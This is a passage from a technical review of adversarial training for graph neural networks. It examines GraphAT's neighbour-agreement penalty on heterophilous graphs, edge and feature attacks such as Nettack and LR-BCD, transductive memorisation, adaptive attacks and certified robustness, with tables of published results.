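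| Method | What it perturbs | What the perturbation increases | Uses neighbours' outputs? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAT | Node features | Divergence from neighbours' predictions | Yes | +1.1 on Cora, +4.1 on Citeseer |
| DGAT | Node features, towards neighbours' features | A worst-case regulariser | Neighbours' features set the direction | Most useful with very few labels |
| Latent adversarial training | First hidden layer | Change in the node's own scores | No | +0.9 on Cora; fewer Nettack successes |
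| SepAT | Node features, all in one direction | Change in the node's own scores | No | −0.5 on clean Cora, +25.3 under its own attack |
| FLAG | Node features | Label loss | No | Up to +2.3 on ogbn-products; −0.8 and −1.1 on ogbn-proteins |
| Spectral adversarial training | Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph | Label loss | No | Better robustness, similar clean accuracy |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | Weights | Label loss | No | +0.7 on Cora, −0.6 on Citeseer in a later test |
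| PerturbEmbedding, adversarial | Hidden layers | Label loss | No | +0.5 on Cora, +5.8 on Squirrel with a GCN |
| EDA-GCL | Edge weights | Distance between linked nodes' embeddings | Yes, from a separate generator | +1.6 on Cora over GRACE |

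## Graphs whose neighbours differ in class

GraphAT penalises disagreement across every edge it samples, whether or not the two nodes belong to the same class. When they belong to different classes, correct predictions disagree, so the penalty grows as the model improves. About 1,000 of Cora's 5,278 edges join nodes of different classes, compared with about 169,000 of 216,933 in Squirrel, one of the Wikipedia graphs.

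### One edge between two classes

Suppose an edge joins node A, labelled class 1, to node B, labelled class 0, and the model gives each node a probability $p$ for its own correct class. Leaving out the perturbation, the loss for this pair is

$$L(p)=-2\log p+2\beta\,(2p-1)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of the two nodes, which falls as $p$ approaches 1. The second is $\beta$ times the KL divergence in both directions. It is zero at $p=0.5$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

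At $p=0.9$, a small increase in node A's score lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.10 and raises the divergence at a rate of 1.20. The two effects balance when $\beta$ is about 0.08. With $\beta=1$, the regulariser's gradient is twelve times as large as the supervised loss's, so training makes both predictions less confident. The table shows where $p$ settles if the model can set the two predictions freely.

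| Regulariser weight $\beta$ | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.52 |

All five weights are in the range that Feng and colleagues searched, and their published commands use 0.5 and 1.

Both nodes stay in the right class because both have labels. If B had no label, only the regulariser would act directly on its prediction, and the loss for the pair would be lowest when the model put both nodes in class 1. Labelled nodes with features like B's can still move its prediction towards class 0, since all nodes share the same weights. In Cora, about 95% of papers have no training label, so almost every cross-class edge has at least one unlabelled node.

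When neighbours A and B differ in class, the perturbation adds to the conflict between making their predictions agree and classifying them correctly. If the model already classifies both correctly, moving A's prediction away from B's makes the model more confident in A's correct class, and GraphAT then trains the model to undo that.

A node with several neighbours is less exposed to one from another class, because GraphAT in effect compares the node's prediction with a composite of its neighbours' predictions. If three of A's four neighbours are in class 1 and all four are equally confident, the composite still favours class 1. This is probably why GraphAT can help on Cora despite its 1,000 cross-class edges. On Squirrel, a typical node's neighbours are spread almost evenly over five classes, so their composite would be close to uniform, and the penalty would mainly make predictions less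 confident without favouring any particular wrong class.

### Homophily in the test graphs

Alongside edge homophily, the share of same-class edges, Yang and colleagues list a measure that corrects for class size:

$$\hat h=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\max\!\left(0,\;h_k-\frac{n_k}{N}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $n_k$ is the number of nodes in class $k$, and $h_k$ is the share of edges from class-$k$ nodes that lead to other class-$k$ nodes. The measure is 1 if every edge stays within a class and 0 if no class links to itself more often than its size predicts. The adjusted homophily of Platonov and colleagues is slightly different and gives Citeseer 0.67 instead of 0.63.

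| Graph | Classes | Edge homophily | Random wiring, equal classes | Class-corrected | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.766 | 4 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.627 | 3 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.664 | 4 |
| Chameleon | 5 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.062 | 32 |
| Squirrel | 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 83 |
| Film | 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.011 | 8 |
| Penn94 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.046 | 66 |

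Edges in the last four graphs are close to random with respect to class, although researchers usually call these graphs heterophilous. In Penn94, the label is a student's gender, and a friend's gender is almost no help in predicting it. In Chameleon and Squirrel, the label is a page's level of traffic, and linked pages share a label only slightly more often than chance. These graphs therefore don't test strong heterophily, in which nodes link to their own class less often than chance.

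### What VAT does to accuracy on these graphs

Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of adversarial training on a GCN. The table gives percentage accuracy over five runs, and a dash means the method ran out of memory.

| Graph | GCN | VAT | Edge perturbation | Weight perturbation | FLAG | PerturbEmbedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.28 | 88.37 | 87.81 | 87.97 | 87.48 | 88.13 |
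| Citeseer | 76.68 | 78.22 | 78.01 | 76.07 | 75.48 | 78.63 |
| Pubmed | 87.38 | 86.83 | 87.70 | 86.28 | 87.88 | 87.99 |
| Chameleon | 64.56 | 59.17 | 59.69 | 47.15 | 66.49 | 68.51 |
| Squirrel | 50.72 | 27.91 | 39.02 | 31.58 | 50.10 | 56.52 |
| Film | 29.14 | 29.14 | 30.65 | 29.45 | 29.23 | 30.25 |
| Penn94 | 82.10 | 55.98 | 72.38 | – | – | 82.98 |

VAT raised accuracy by about one point on Cora but lowered it by 5 points on Chameleon, 23 on Squirrel and 26 on Penn94. Its 56% accuracy on Penn94, which has two classes, is not far above chance.

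This is only indirect evidence about GraphAT. VAT attacks a node's own prediction, and its loss does not require linked nodes to agree, so edges between classes do not directly conflict with it. Perturbing edges or weights also sharply lowered accuracy on Chameleon and Squirrel, and neither method's objective compares neighbours.

Density may explain the losses just as well as low homophily does. Chameleon, Squirrel and Penn94 average 32 to 83 links per node, so the same budget per node allows a much larger total change. Film has the lowest class-corrected homophily of all the graphs but only about 8 links per node, and no method lowered its accuracy. The Film result is weak support, though, because a GCN's accuracy there is already so low that it has little room to fall, and VAT's mean and spread are identical to the ordinary GCN's, which may be a copying error.

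The VAT results may also be mislabelled. Yang and colleagues' text names four earlier methods for this comparison, including GraphAT but not VAT, while their table has a row for VAT and none for GraphAT. If that row is really GraphAT, it is a direct test, and GraphAT performs very poorly. If the label is correct, GraphAT is untested on these graphs, and no direct test on any other graph with low homophily seems to have been published.

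A static penalty is closer to graph adversarial training than VAT is, because it also pushes neighbours to agree. Stretcu, Viswanathan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Agreement Models for Semi-Supervised Learning*, added an unweighted penalty on the distance between linked nodes' hidden representations. With a GCN of 1,024 hidden units, accuracy on Pubmed fell from 78.5% to 68.9%, even though 80% of Pubmed's edges join papers of the same class. With 128 hidden units, it fell by only 0.7 points. Enforcing agreement can therefore reduce accuracy even on a homophilous graph, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the neural network.

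### Why harmful edges tend to join unlike nodes

An attacker who can change edges exploits the same assumption. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that on a homophilous graph, any single edge change that hurts the target's classification must reduce homophily, either by adding a link to a node of another class or by removing a link to one of the same class. The proof covers a two-layer GNN without non-linear steps, on a simplified graph where features reveal the class apart from uniform noise.

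When most links join nodes of different classes, the effect of adding a link depends on how many links the two nodes already have. In a graph with five classes where only 5% of links stay within a class, a node with 20 neighbours draws about 10% of its features from its own class and 23% from each of the others after one round of averaging. Linking a well-connected target to such a node can therefore make the target harder to classify even if they share a class. A node with few neighbours keeps mostly its own features, so linking the target to it is harmful only if their classes differ.

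For a target with 10 links in a graph with five classes, the theorem's threshold is about seven links for the other node. The theorem also requires homophily below the level of random wiring. Chameleon and Squirrel are slightly above that level, so on average this exception wouldn't apply to them.

Zhu and colleagues then ran Nettack on FB100 and Snap with one edge change per target and examined the changes that worked. FB100 is a friendship network with two classes and edge homophily of 0.53, and Snap is a patent citation network with five classes and edge homophily of 0.13.

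| Graph | Successful changes | Additions | Joined different true classes | Joined different predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 51 | 100% | 65% | 100% |

Almost all the nodes that Nettack linked to its targets on FB100 and Snap had only one or two links. Some shared the target's true class, but the GCN had misclassified them, and the attack spread that mistake.

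If the attacker adds such an edge before training, GraphAT treats it like any other. The GCN already averages the wrong features across the edge, and the regulariser would also train the two nodes' predictions to agree. Nodes with few neighbours would be affected most. With one neighbour sampled per step, a paper with one real citation and one added edge would be compared across the added edge half the time, and a paper with 20 real citations and one added edge about 5% of the time. If the attacker adds the edge after training, the regulariser is never applied to it, so only the averaging does damage.

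The regulariser also puts its largest penalties on these edges. *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) proved for a similar simplified graph that adding a cross-class edge or deleting a same-class edge raises the average squared distance between linked nodes' features. In the paper's experiments, this distance grew with the share of edges that the attack changed. If predictions follow features, the predictions at the two ends of an added edge start far apart, so training pushes harder to close that gap than the gaps across most genuine edges.

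No published experiment appears to measure this extra damage. But in a test by Li and colleagues, GraphVAT did better than an ordinary GCN under Nettack, so any harm from agreeing across added edges was smaller than the method's benefits there.

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found that the low-homophily graphs they tested were easier to attack than the high-homophily ones with one change per target, but harder with five. They ran seven attacks on four undefended graph neural networks. One change caused misclassification in 34.0% of cases on the low-homophily graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, compared with 27.8% on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. With five changes, the rates were 46.9% and 52.2%, respectively.

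The choice of attack matters more than these averages suggest. A single change by Nettack after training fooled a GCN in 29.6% of cases on Cora but only 1.9% on Squirrel. Another attack, PR-BCD, succeeded in 69.9% of cases on Squirrel. Strong results against Nettack alone on Squirrel are therefore very weak evidence that a defence works.

### Weighting or dropping edges before the penalty

An obvious repair is to multiply each edge's divergence by a weight $w_{ij}$, an estimate of the probability that its two nodes share a class:

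$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}w_{ij}\,d\big(f(x_i+r_i^g,\,G\,|\,\Theta),\;f(x_j,\,G\,|\,\Theta)\big)$$

In the example of nodes A and B, a weight of 0.1 would reduce the effective $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 and raise the probability of the correct class from 0.60 to 0.88. The same weights should be used to calculate $r_i^g$. Otherwise GraphAT would still compute perturbations to break agreement across edges where it hardly penalises disagreement.

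Stretcu and colleagues tested this kind of weighting with a static penalty. A second network, the agreement model, encodes both nodes' features, squares the difference between the encodings, and predicts whether the labels match. It trains on edges that join two labelled nodes, and there are few of these. If Cora's 140 labelled papers were spread at random, only about 14 edges would join two of them. To create more such edges, the classifier adds its most confident predictions to the labelled set after each round, and both networks train again. The table gives accuracy for a GCN with 128 hidden units.

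| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9 | 68.1 | 76.9 |
| Unweighted penalty | 81.4 | 68.9 | 76.2 |
| Learned weights and added labels | 86.2 | 73.5 | 86.0 |

The gains are large, but much of the improvement could come from the added labels rather than the weights. In separate tests on noisy graphs, Stretcu and colleagues report accuracy improvements of up to 18% when only 5% of edges joined nodes with the same label. This is the best available evidence that an agreement penalty can work when many edges join nodes with different labels, though the tests involved no adversarial perturbation.

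A simpler version drops doubtful edges altogether. *Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks for Noisy Graphs with Sparse Labels* (2022) predicts a weight for each pair of nodes and applies a squared-difference penalty only where the weight exceeds a threshold. This penalty is also static, but unlike fixed weights on existing edges, it can connect similar nodes that the original graph left unlinked.

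Using feature similarity to choose which edges to keep takes less computation, but it depends on homophily. According to *Towards Robust Graph Structural Learning Beyond Homophily via Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (2024), GCN-Jaccard removes edges between nodes whose features overlap little, and GNNGuard gives more weight to edges between similar nodes and prunes the rest during training. When Zhu and colleagues used Nettack to alter the graph before training, GNNGuard classified 58.3% of targets correctly on Cora but 0.6% on FB100.

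Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard removed every edge from Chameleon. Its misclassification rate was zero under all seven attacks only because the attacks had no edges left to exploit. GraphAT's penalty would also have no edges to apply to. RUNG, which changes how the network aggregates neighbours, was the strongest defence on Chameleon and Squirrel. It kept misclassification below 3% for one change after training, but the rate reached 20.5% on Squirrel when the attack came before training.

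Other methods repair the graph first. *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* learns a new adjacency matrix that stays close to the original and to its second and sometimes third powers, which reflect the number of short paths between nodes. A fake citation between papers with no other connection adds few such paths, so it gets little weight. *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily* (2024) describes LHS, which looks for a hidden homophilous structure within a heterophilous graph. GraphAT could compute its penalty on either repaired graph, but no one seems to have published a test of either combination.

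Zhu and colleagues changed the network instead, keeping each node's own representation separate from the average of its neighbours'. GraphSAGE, which has this design, classified 36.7% of Nettack's targets correctly on Cora and 33.9% on FB100, compared with 18.3% and 0% for a GCN. Combined with a low-rank approximation of the graph, it reached 71.7% and 60.0%. The design alone was not enough in every network. GPR-GNN also has it, but classified only 2.8% of targets correctly on FB100.

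Separate representations make it easier for a network to give linked nodes different predictions, but GraphAT's unweighted penalty would discourage this. Even with such a network, one therefore still has to decide which edges the penalty should cover.

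## Deliberate attacks and how robustness is tested

Papers in this area use "robust" for three aims: better accuracy on clean data, stability under small feature changes, and resistance to an adversary who may also add or delete edges. GraphAT trains for the first two, and its perturbations leave the edges unchanged.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A fully connected network ignores citations, so forged ones cannot affect it, but it is far less accurate than a GCN on clean data. A model that assigns every paper to the same topic makes the same predictions under any attack, but those predictions are useless.

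### Training on changed edges

A structure perturbation changes the adjacency matrix $A$ and leaves the node features alone. Training against it uses the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, with a whole graph in place of an image:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde A\in\mathcal B(A)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(f_\theta(X,\tilde A)_i,\,y_i\big)$$

The set $\mathcal B(A)$ contains every graph the attacker may produce, and the sum runs over the $M$ labelled nodes. Each training step searches for a damaging graph in this set and updates the model's weights using that graph instead of the clean one.

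The search is discrete, and an attacker with only five changes on Cora has about $5\times10^{30}$ combinations to choose from. Attacks usually get around this by giving each pair of papers a number between 0 and 1, treated as the probability of flipping it (adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one). PGD can then raise the loss by gradient steps. After each step, a projection brings the sum of these numbers back within the budget. If three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the budget is 2, the projection subtracts 0.1 from each. Finally, the attack samples several graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one that stays within the budget.

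Early versions limited only the total number of changes. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Gosch, Geisler and colleagues argue that this limit is too loose for node classification. On Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, they calculate that a 5% budget allows 798 changes, while the average paper in the dataset has 5.68 links. The attacker can use many of these changes on a few papers and replace all their neighbours. If a paper with two links suddenly has ten links to another field, its correct label may be different, so training the model to ignore the new links could be a mistake.

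Their attack, LR-BCD, therefore also limits the changes at each node, usually to half its number of links, rounded down. A paper with five links can gain or lose up to two. A paper with one link can't be changed directly, but an attack can still affect it through its neighbour.

LR-BCD also saves memory by working on one random block of pairs at a time. It takes a gradient step on the block, then goes through the proposed changes from largest to smallest and accepts each one that fits both budgets. It keeps the useful pairs and draws new ones to replace the rest. On ogbn-arxiv, with about 170,000 papers, training with LR-BCD took less than 20 gigabytes of memory and about ten seconds per epoch. Gosch and colleagues estimate that the earlier approach, which handles all pairs at once, would need several terabytes.

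### Perfect robustness by memorising the graph

Gosch and colleagues mainly criticise earlier work for using the transductive setting, in which the model sees the test nodes during training and the attacker then changes the same graph. A model can be perfectly robust in this setting without having learned anything about resisting attacks.

Suppose training uses the clean graph $\mathcal G=(X,A)$ and the attacker later presents $\tilde{\mathcal G}=(\tilde X,\tilde A)$. Take any trained classifier $f$ and store the clean graph alongside it. Whenever the classifier receives a changed graph, discard it and use the stored one:

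$$\tilde f(\tilde{\mathcal G})=f(\mathcal G)$$

The attacker's changes never reach the classifier, so its error under attack equals its clean error. An attacker can leave the graph unchanged, so no model can have a lower error under attack than on clean data. A classifier with the lowest possible clean error, combined with the stored graph, therefore also has the lowest possible error under attack, which solves the min-max problem.

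The argument covers feature changes as well as edge changes, because the stored graph replaces both $\tilde X$ and $\tilde A$. It requires only that the nodes keep their identities, so that the model can match each one to its stored record.

Nobody would deploy this defence, because it would also discard every genuine new citation, but it shows that a high score in this setting isn't enough to tell whether a model resists attacks or has memorised the answers.

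The argument does not hold in the inductive setting, where the test nodes arrive after training, because there is no stored clean version of a paper that was absent during training.

### Pseudo-labels in the earlier results

An actual GNN has no such lookup table, so Gosch and colleagues also checked whether memorisation happens in practice. They examined the edge-based training method that Xu, Chen and colleagues published in 2019, which includes self-training. In self-training, a first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, for all the others. A second model then trains on the pseudo-labels as if they were real. In the transductive setting, these include the first model's clean predictions for the test nodes.

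Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with self-training, adversarial training, both or neither, using attacks that changed 10% of the edges. Most of the added robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust. The results were similar for other networks, for attacks that changed 5% of the edges, and on Citeseer.

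They then achieved almost perfect robustness by training a more flexible network, GPRGNN, with pseudo-labels against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contains. Its accuracy on Cora was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack of that size. The worst of four attacks reduced it only to 80.6%. GPRGNN had learned to ignore the edges and predict each paper's pseudo-label from its own features.

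That shortcut works only against edge changes, because a network that relies entirely on a paper's own words is fully exposed to an attacker who edits those words. The theoretical argument applies to feature attacks like GraphAT's, but this experiment doesn't show that a trained network would learn a similar shortcut against them.

### Learnable diffusion and unseen test nodes

GPRGNN can ignore edges because it learns how far to spread information. It first transforms each node's features with an ordinary network to get $H$, then computes

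$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\hat A^kH\Big)$$

with $K=10$ in these experiments. The coefficient $\gamma_0$ is the weight on a node's own information, $\gamma_1$ the weight on the result of one round of averaging, and so on. A GCN's averaging is fixed, whereas GPRGNN learns the coefficients together with its other weights. If only $\gamma_0$ is non-zero, the network ignores the graph. Gosch and colleagues call the combination of such learnable diffusion with adversarial training "robust diffusion".

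The limits on the attacker affect which coefficients GPRGNN learns. With only a global limit, $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_2$ and, to a lesser extent, $\gamma_4$ dominated, and the odd coefficients were close to zero. The even coefficients mostly recover a node's own information, because part of it travels to the node's neighbours and back in two rounds of averaging. With limits at each node, GPRGNN kept using information from neighbouring nodes.

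For their main results, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them back only for evaluation. They labelled 20 nodes per class for training and held out 10% of all nodes for testing. Self-training is legitimate in this setup because no test nodes receive pseudo-labels.

The table gives accuracy after an LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget, averaged over three splits. The last column is the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained model.

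| Graph | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN with pseudo-labels | GPRGNN with pseudo-labels and adversarial training | Last model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Cora | 47.9 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 82.4 |
| Cora-ML | 48.5 | 57.1 | 65.5 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| Pubmed | 52.8 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 | 80.5 |

On Citeseer, the final model scores 24.8 points above the ordinary GCN. Changing the network adds 5.5 of those points, pseudo-labels add 12.9 and adversarial training adds 6.4. Adversarial training adds the most on Pubmed, 12.9 points, and the least on Cora, where its 2.4 points are no larger than the uncertainty from three splits. So adversarial training does help on unseen nodes, but pseudo-labels add more on two of the four graphs.

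The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the network. With a GCN in place of GPRGNN, it added only 1.0 to 3.6 points over pseudo-labels alone. This supports the view of Gosch and colleagues that fixed averaging limited earlier methods.

The robust models lost little or no clean accuracy on the citation graphs in the table, but they lost some on Squirrel. There, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary GCN from 42.0% to 15.8%, and that of the adversarially trained GPRGNN from 37.8% to 33.8%.

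The benefit was much smaller on ogbn-arxiv. Under an LR-BCD attack with a 5% budget, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 54.6% to 55.9%. Under a 10% attack with no per-node limit, the adversarially trained model was slightly less accurate than the ordinarily trained one, at 48.4% against 50.3%. Gosch and colleagues emphasise a more favourable comparison, in which a model trained with a 10% budget withstood twice as many changes before its accuracy fell below that of a network that ignores edges.

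They also computed certificates by randomised smoothing, which classifies each node in many random versions of the graph and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, then with high probability no attack within a given budget can overturn it. On Citeseer, the vote was correct and certified against three added edges for 1.7% of nodes with an ordinary GCN, 44.1% with an ordinary GPRGNN and 69.1% with a GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD.

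These certificates favour networks that rely little on edges. Each random version of the graph drops 60% of the existing edges and adds 1% of the missing ones. On a graph of 2,000 papers, that adds about 20 random links per paper, enough to make a GCN unreliable even without an attack. The GCN's majority vote was correct for only 38.3% of nodes.

### Consequences for GraphAT

GraphAT's regulariser also covers the test nodes, so it trains the model to make its predictions for perturbed test nodes match its predictions for their unperturbed neighbours. These targets resemble pseudo-labels, except that they come from adjacent nodes and change at every training step. When Feng and colleagues later perturbed the test nodes' features, the model had already learned to be stable around those inputs.

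Part of the measured stability could therefore be specific to those papers. A fairer test would hold out some papers and their citations, train GraphAT on the rest, then add the missing papers and attack them. If the attacks reduced accuracy no more than before, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation.

Gosch and colleagues did not run this test. They list GraphAT among earlier transductive methods that train on feature attacks, but their experiments cover only edge attacks, and they describe feature perturbations as out of scope. Their finding about pseudo-labels is evidence against one edge-based method, so it gives only indirect reason to doubt GraphAT.

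The criticism also does not apply to GraphAT's clean accuracy, because filling in the missing labels of a known graph is a legitimate task, and using the unlabelled nodes is part of it. It applies only when someone attacks that graph and treats the result as evidence about future data.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Even on unseen nodes, testing a model with an attack gives only an upper bound on its robustness, because a better attack might find a more damaging change. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence. A non-adaptive attack typically computes its changes on an undefended GCN and applies them unaltered to the defended model.

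In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 published defences, chose seven before running any experiments, and wrote a separate attack for each. For attacks on the whole test set, they measured robustness as the area between the model's accuracy curve, plotted over increasing attack budgets, and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. When the model's accuracy falls below that network's, discarding the graph would give better results. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

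Adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by about 40% on average. In attacks on the whole test set, almost half the defences did worse than a well-tuned GCN with no defence, and most of the others made little difference.

A defence can look strong when it is tested with an attack that wasn't designed for it. SVD-GCN, for example, uses a low-rank approximation of the graph, which filters out most of the edges that Nettack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that links to well-connected nodes tend to survive this filter. To avoid wasting changes on edges that would be filtered out, they weighted each candidate edge by how much of it would survive, and accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% with only 2% of edges changed. The first version of this attack took them about three days to work out, compared with half an hour for an attack on Jaccard-GCN, which deletes edges between papers with few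 words in common.

This result also weakens the evidence that spectral adversarial training and GraphSAGE with a low-rank approximation are robust, since some of it comes from tests with Nettack. The same goes for latent adversarial training and GraphVAT, whose results under Nettack are best read as upper bounds on their robustness.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also warn against using the training loss, cross-entropy, to guide an attack. Lowering the correct class's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 raises the cross-entropy by 2.3, but the node was already misclassified. With two classes, lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the prediction but raises the cross-entropy by only 0.2. They instead used losses based on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. For attacks on many nodes, they gave no reward for further damage to nodes that were already misclassified.

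GraphAT's own stability test did not target this margin either. A stronger test would target it, taking several gradient steps through the trained GraphAT model and restarting from different points. This is fairly easy for methods that perturb only features, because no discrete search is needed.

Mujkanovic and colleagues did not do this either. They class GraphAT as robust training and exclude that whole category, partly because adversarial training assumes access to a clean graph. If the attacker alters the graph before training, the defence would search for worst cases around the altered version and might reinforce the attack. An adaptive attack before training would also need too much computation, because it would have to simulate every attack carried out during training. Finally, they considered adversarial training on edges an unsolved problem that needed its own paper, which several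 of them later wrote with Gosch.

Feature attacks received little attention in the defences they surveyed. Of the seven they tested, only SVD-GCN also tries to protect features, and in preliminary experiments it was not much more robust than a GCN, even to non-adaptive changes. They suggest that future feature tests compare defences with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges without using features.

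### Certified training against changed words

Certificates avoid the arms race between attacks and defences. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced one for GCNs with binary features. The attacker may add or remove at most $q$ words in any one paper and at most $Q$ words in total, anywhere in the target's receptive field. For a target whose class is $y^*$, the certificate concerns the smallest possible margin over each rival class $y$:

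$$m(y^*,y)=\min_{\tilde X\in\mathcal X_{q,Q}}\big[f(\tilde X,A)_{y^*}-f(\tilde X,A)_{y}\big]$$

where $f$ gives the scores before the softmax. If this margin is positive for every rival, the prediction is safe.

For a linear model, one can calculate the margin by hand. Suppose a paper's score is the average over itself and two neighbours. In each of the three papers, the most damaging word change lowers its raw margin by 3 and the next most damaging lowers it by 2. If the attacker may change one word per paper ($q=1$), the target's margin can fall by at most $(3+3+3)/3=3$, however large $Q$ is. With $q=2$ and $Q=4$, it can fall by $(3+3+3+2)/3\approx3.7$. A paper with a margin of 3.5 is safe in the first case but not in the second.

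A real GCN contains ReLUs, which make the exact minimum impractical to compute. Zügner and Günnemann replace each ReLU with a simpler region that contains all its possible outputs. For example, if the input to a ReLU can range from −1 to 3, an input of 0 should give exactly 0, but the relaxed version allows any output from 0 to 0.75. Because the relaxation includes outputs the real network can't produce, the calculated margin is never above the true minimum, so a positive margin still proves robustness.

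They also let words change by fractions, which turns a discrete search into a linear programme. This doesn't change the optimal value, because the relaxed problem always has a best solution made of whole-word changes. The calculation can also supply an actual attack, and if that attack changes the prediction in the real GCN, the node is certainly not robust. Some nodes are not certified as either robust or non-robust.

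The bound is differentiable, so it can also guide training. If $\tilde m_k$ is the lower bound on the margin over class $k$, the extra loss for a node is

$$\sum_{k\neq y^*}\max\big(0,\;\mu-\tilde m_k\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the required margin. For labelled nodes, Zügner and Günnemann set it to $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$, which in a two-class comparison means 90% confidence even in the worst case. Unlabelled nodes use their predicted class and a margin of only $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.4$, since that prediction may be wrong and the model should not become too sure of it.

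This loss covers unlabelled nodes, as GraphAT's does. But once a node has its required margin, the loss is zero whatever its neighbours' classes are, so two linked papers can keep different topics without penalty. The attack also edits actual words. Zügner and Günnemann allowed changes to 1% of the vocabulary per paper, or 37 words on Citeseer, whereas even one added word usually exceeds GraphAT's budget.

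Ordinary GCNs had few certifiable nodes and many that were provably vulnerable to attacks with small budgets. In some cases their training made GCNs four times as robust by this measure, with minimal loss of accuracy. The training still used the unlabelled nodes, so the share of certified nodes might be lower among papers that arrive later, but anyone can compute new certificates for those papers.

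*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) provides corresponding certificates for changed edges, based on PageRank and Markov decision processes. Its training method increases the number of certified nodes while maintaining or improving accuracy on unperturbed graphs.

### Matching clean and attacked predictions

GraphAT compares a perturbed node with its neighbours. *HC-Ref* (Pei, Yang and Shen, 2023) applies a similar idea to changed edges, but compares the model's outputs for the same node on the clean graph and on an attacked graph generated by PGD on the edges. Training adds a penalty for differences between these outputs. One phase applies the penalty to the node representations and another applies it to the final classifier.

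Keeping the clean graph in the loss should help the model retain correct information that training only on attacked graphs could destroy. Pei and colleagues report that HC-Ref resists several attacks on two graphs and classifies nodes more accurately than their baselines. But HC-Ref trains on the features of all nodes and uses self-training, a combination that Gosch and colleagues found misleading, so a comparison with self-training alone is needed to judge how much the new penalty adds.

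Pei and colleagues also argue that changed edges are bound to reduce GraphAT's accuracy significantly, because it trains on a fixed graph. This is plausible, but they infer it from GraphAT's design. A model that is less sensitive to features might also lose less accuracy when a false citation brings in the wrong features.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Newer defences often learn to generate the changes. In February 2026, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSynGNN*, proposed a graph transformer that trains alongside a generator of edge changes. For each pair of nodes, the generator produces a flip probability $P_{ij}$, and the classifier receives the softened graph

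$$\tilde A'_{ij}=A_{ij}(1-P_{ij})+(1-A_{ij})P_{ij}$$

With a flip probability of 0.2, an existing edge has weight 0.8 and a missing one has weight 0.2. The generator thus avoids the repeated discrete search. A third network, the discriminator, penalises graphs that look unrealistic as a whole, which partly replaces a perturbation budget.

Fu and colleagues tested robustness on ogbn-proteins by randomly deleting 5% of the edges and adding another 5%. AdvSynGNN's ROC-AUC fell by 2.05%, compared with 7.95% for a GCN and 5.12% for SGFormer, another graph transformer. These results show resistance to noisy data, but random changes are much weaker than deliberate ones. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer with a 25% budget. DICE, a partly random attack that deletes links within classes and adds links between them, reduced the GCN's accuracy from 73.4% to 68.8%, while PGD reduced it to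 46.4%.

AdvSynGNN's baselines in that test also include none of the dedicated defences from the adaptive-attack studies, such as GRAND or the adversarially trained GPRGNN, so the results can't show whether AdvSynGNN is stronger than those defences.

RUNG's results in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues showed that the strongest defence also depends on the graph and on when the attack happens. Like learnable diffusion, RUNG changes how the network combines information from neighbouring nodes, so some of the most robust results against edge perturbations have come from changing the network as well as the training.

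Recent tests against feature attacks, which are closer to GraphAT's purpose, are uneven. Cao and colleagues used multi-step attacks in 2025, but in 2026 Mafi and colleagues tested SepAT only against the attack used to train it.
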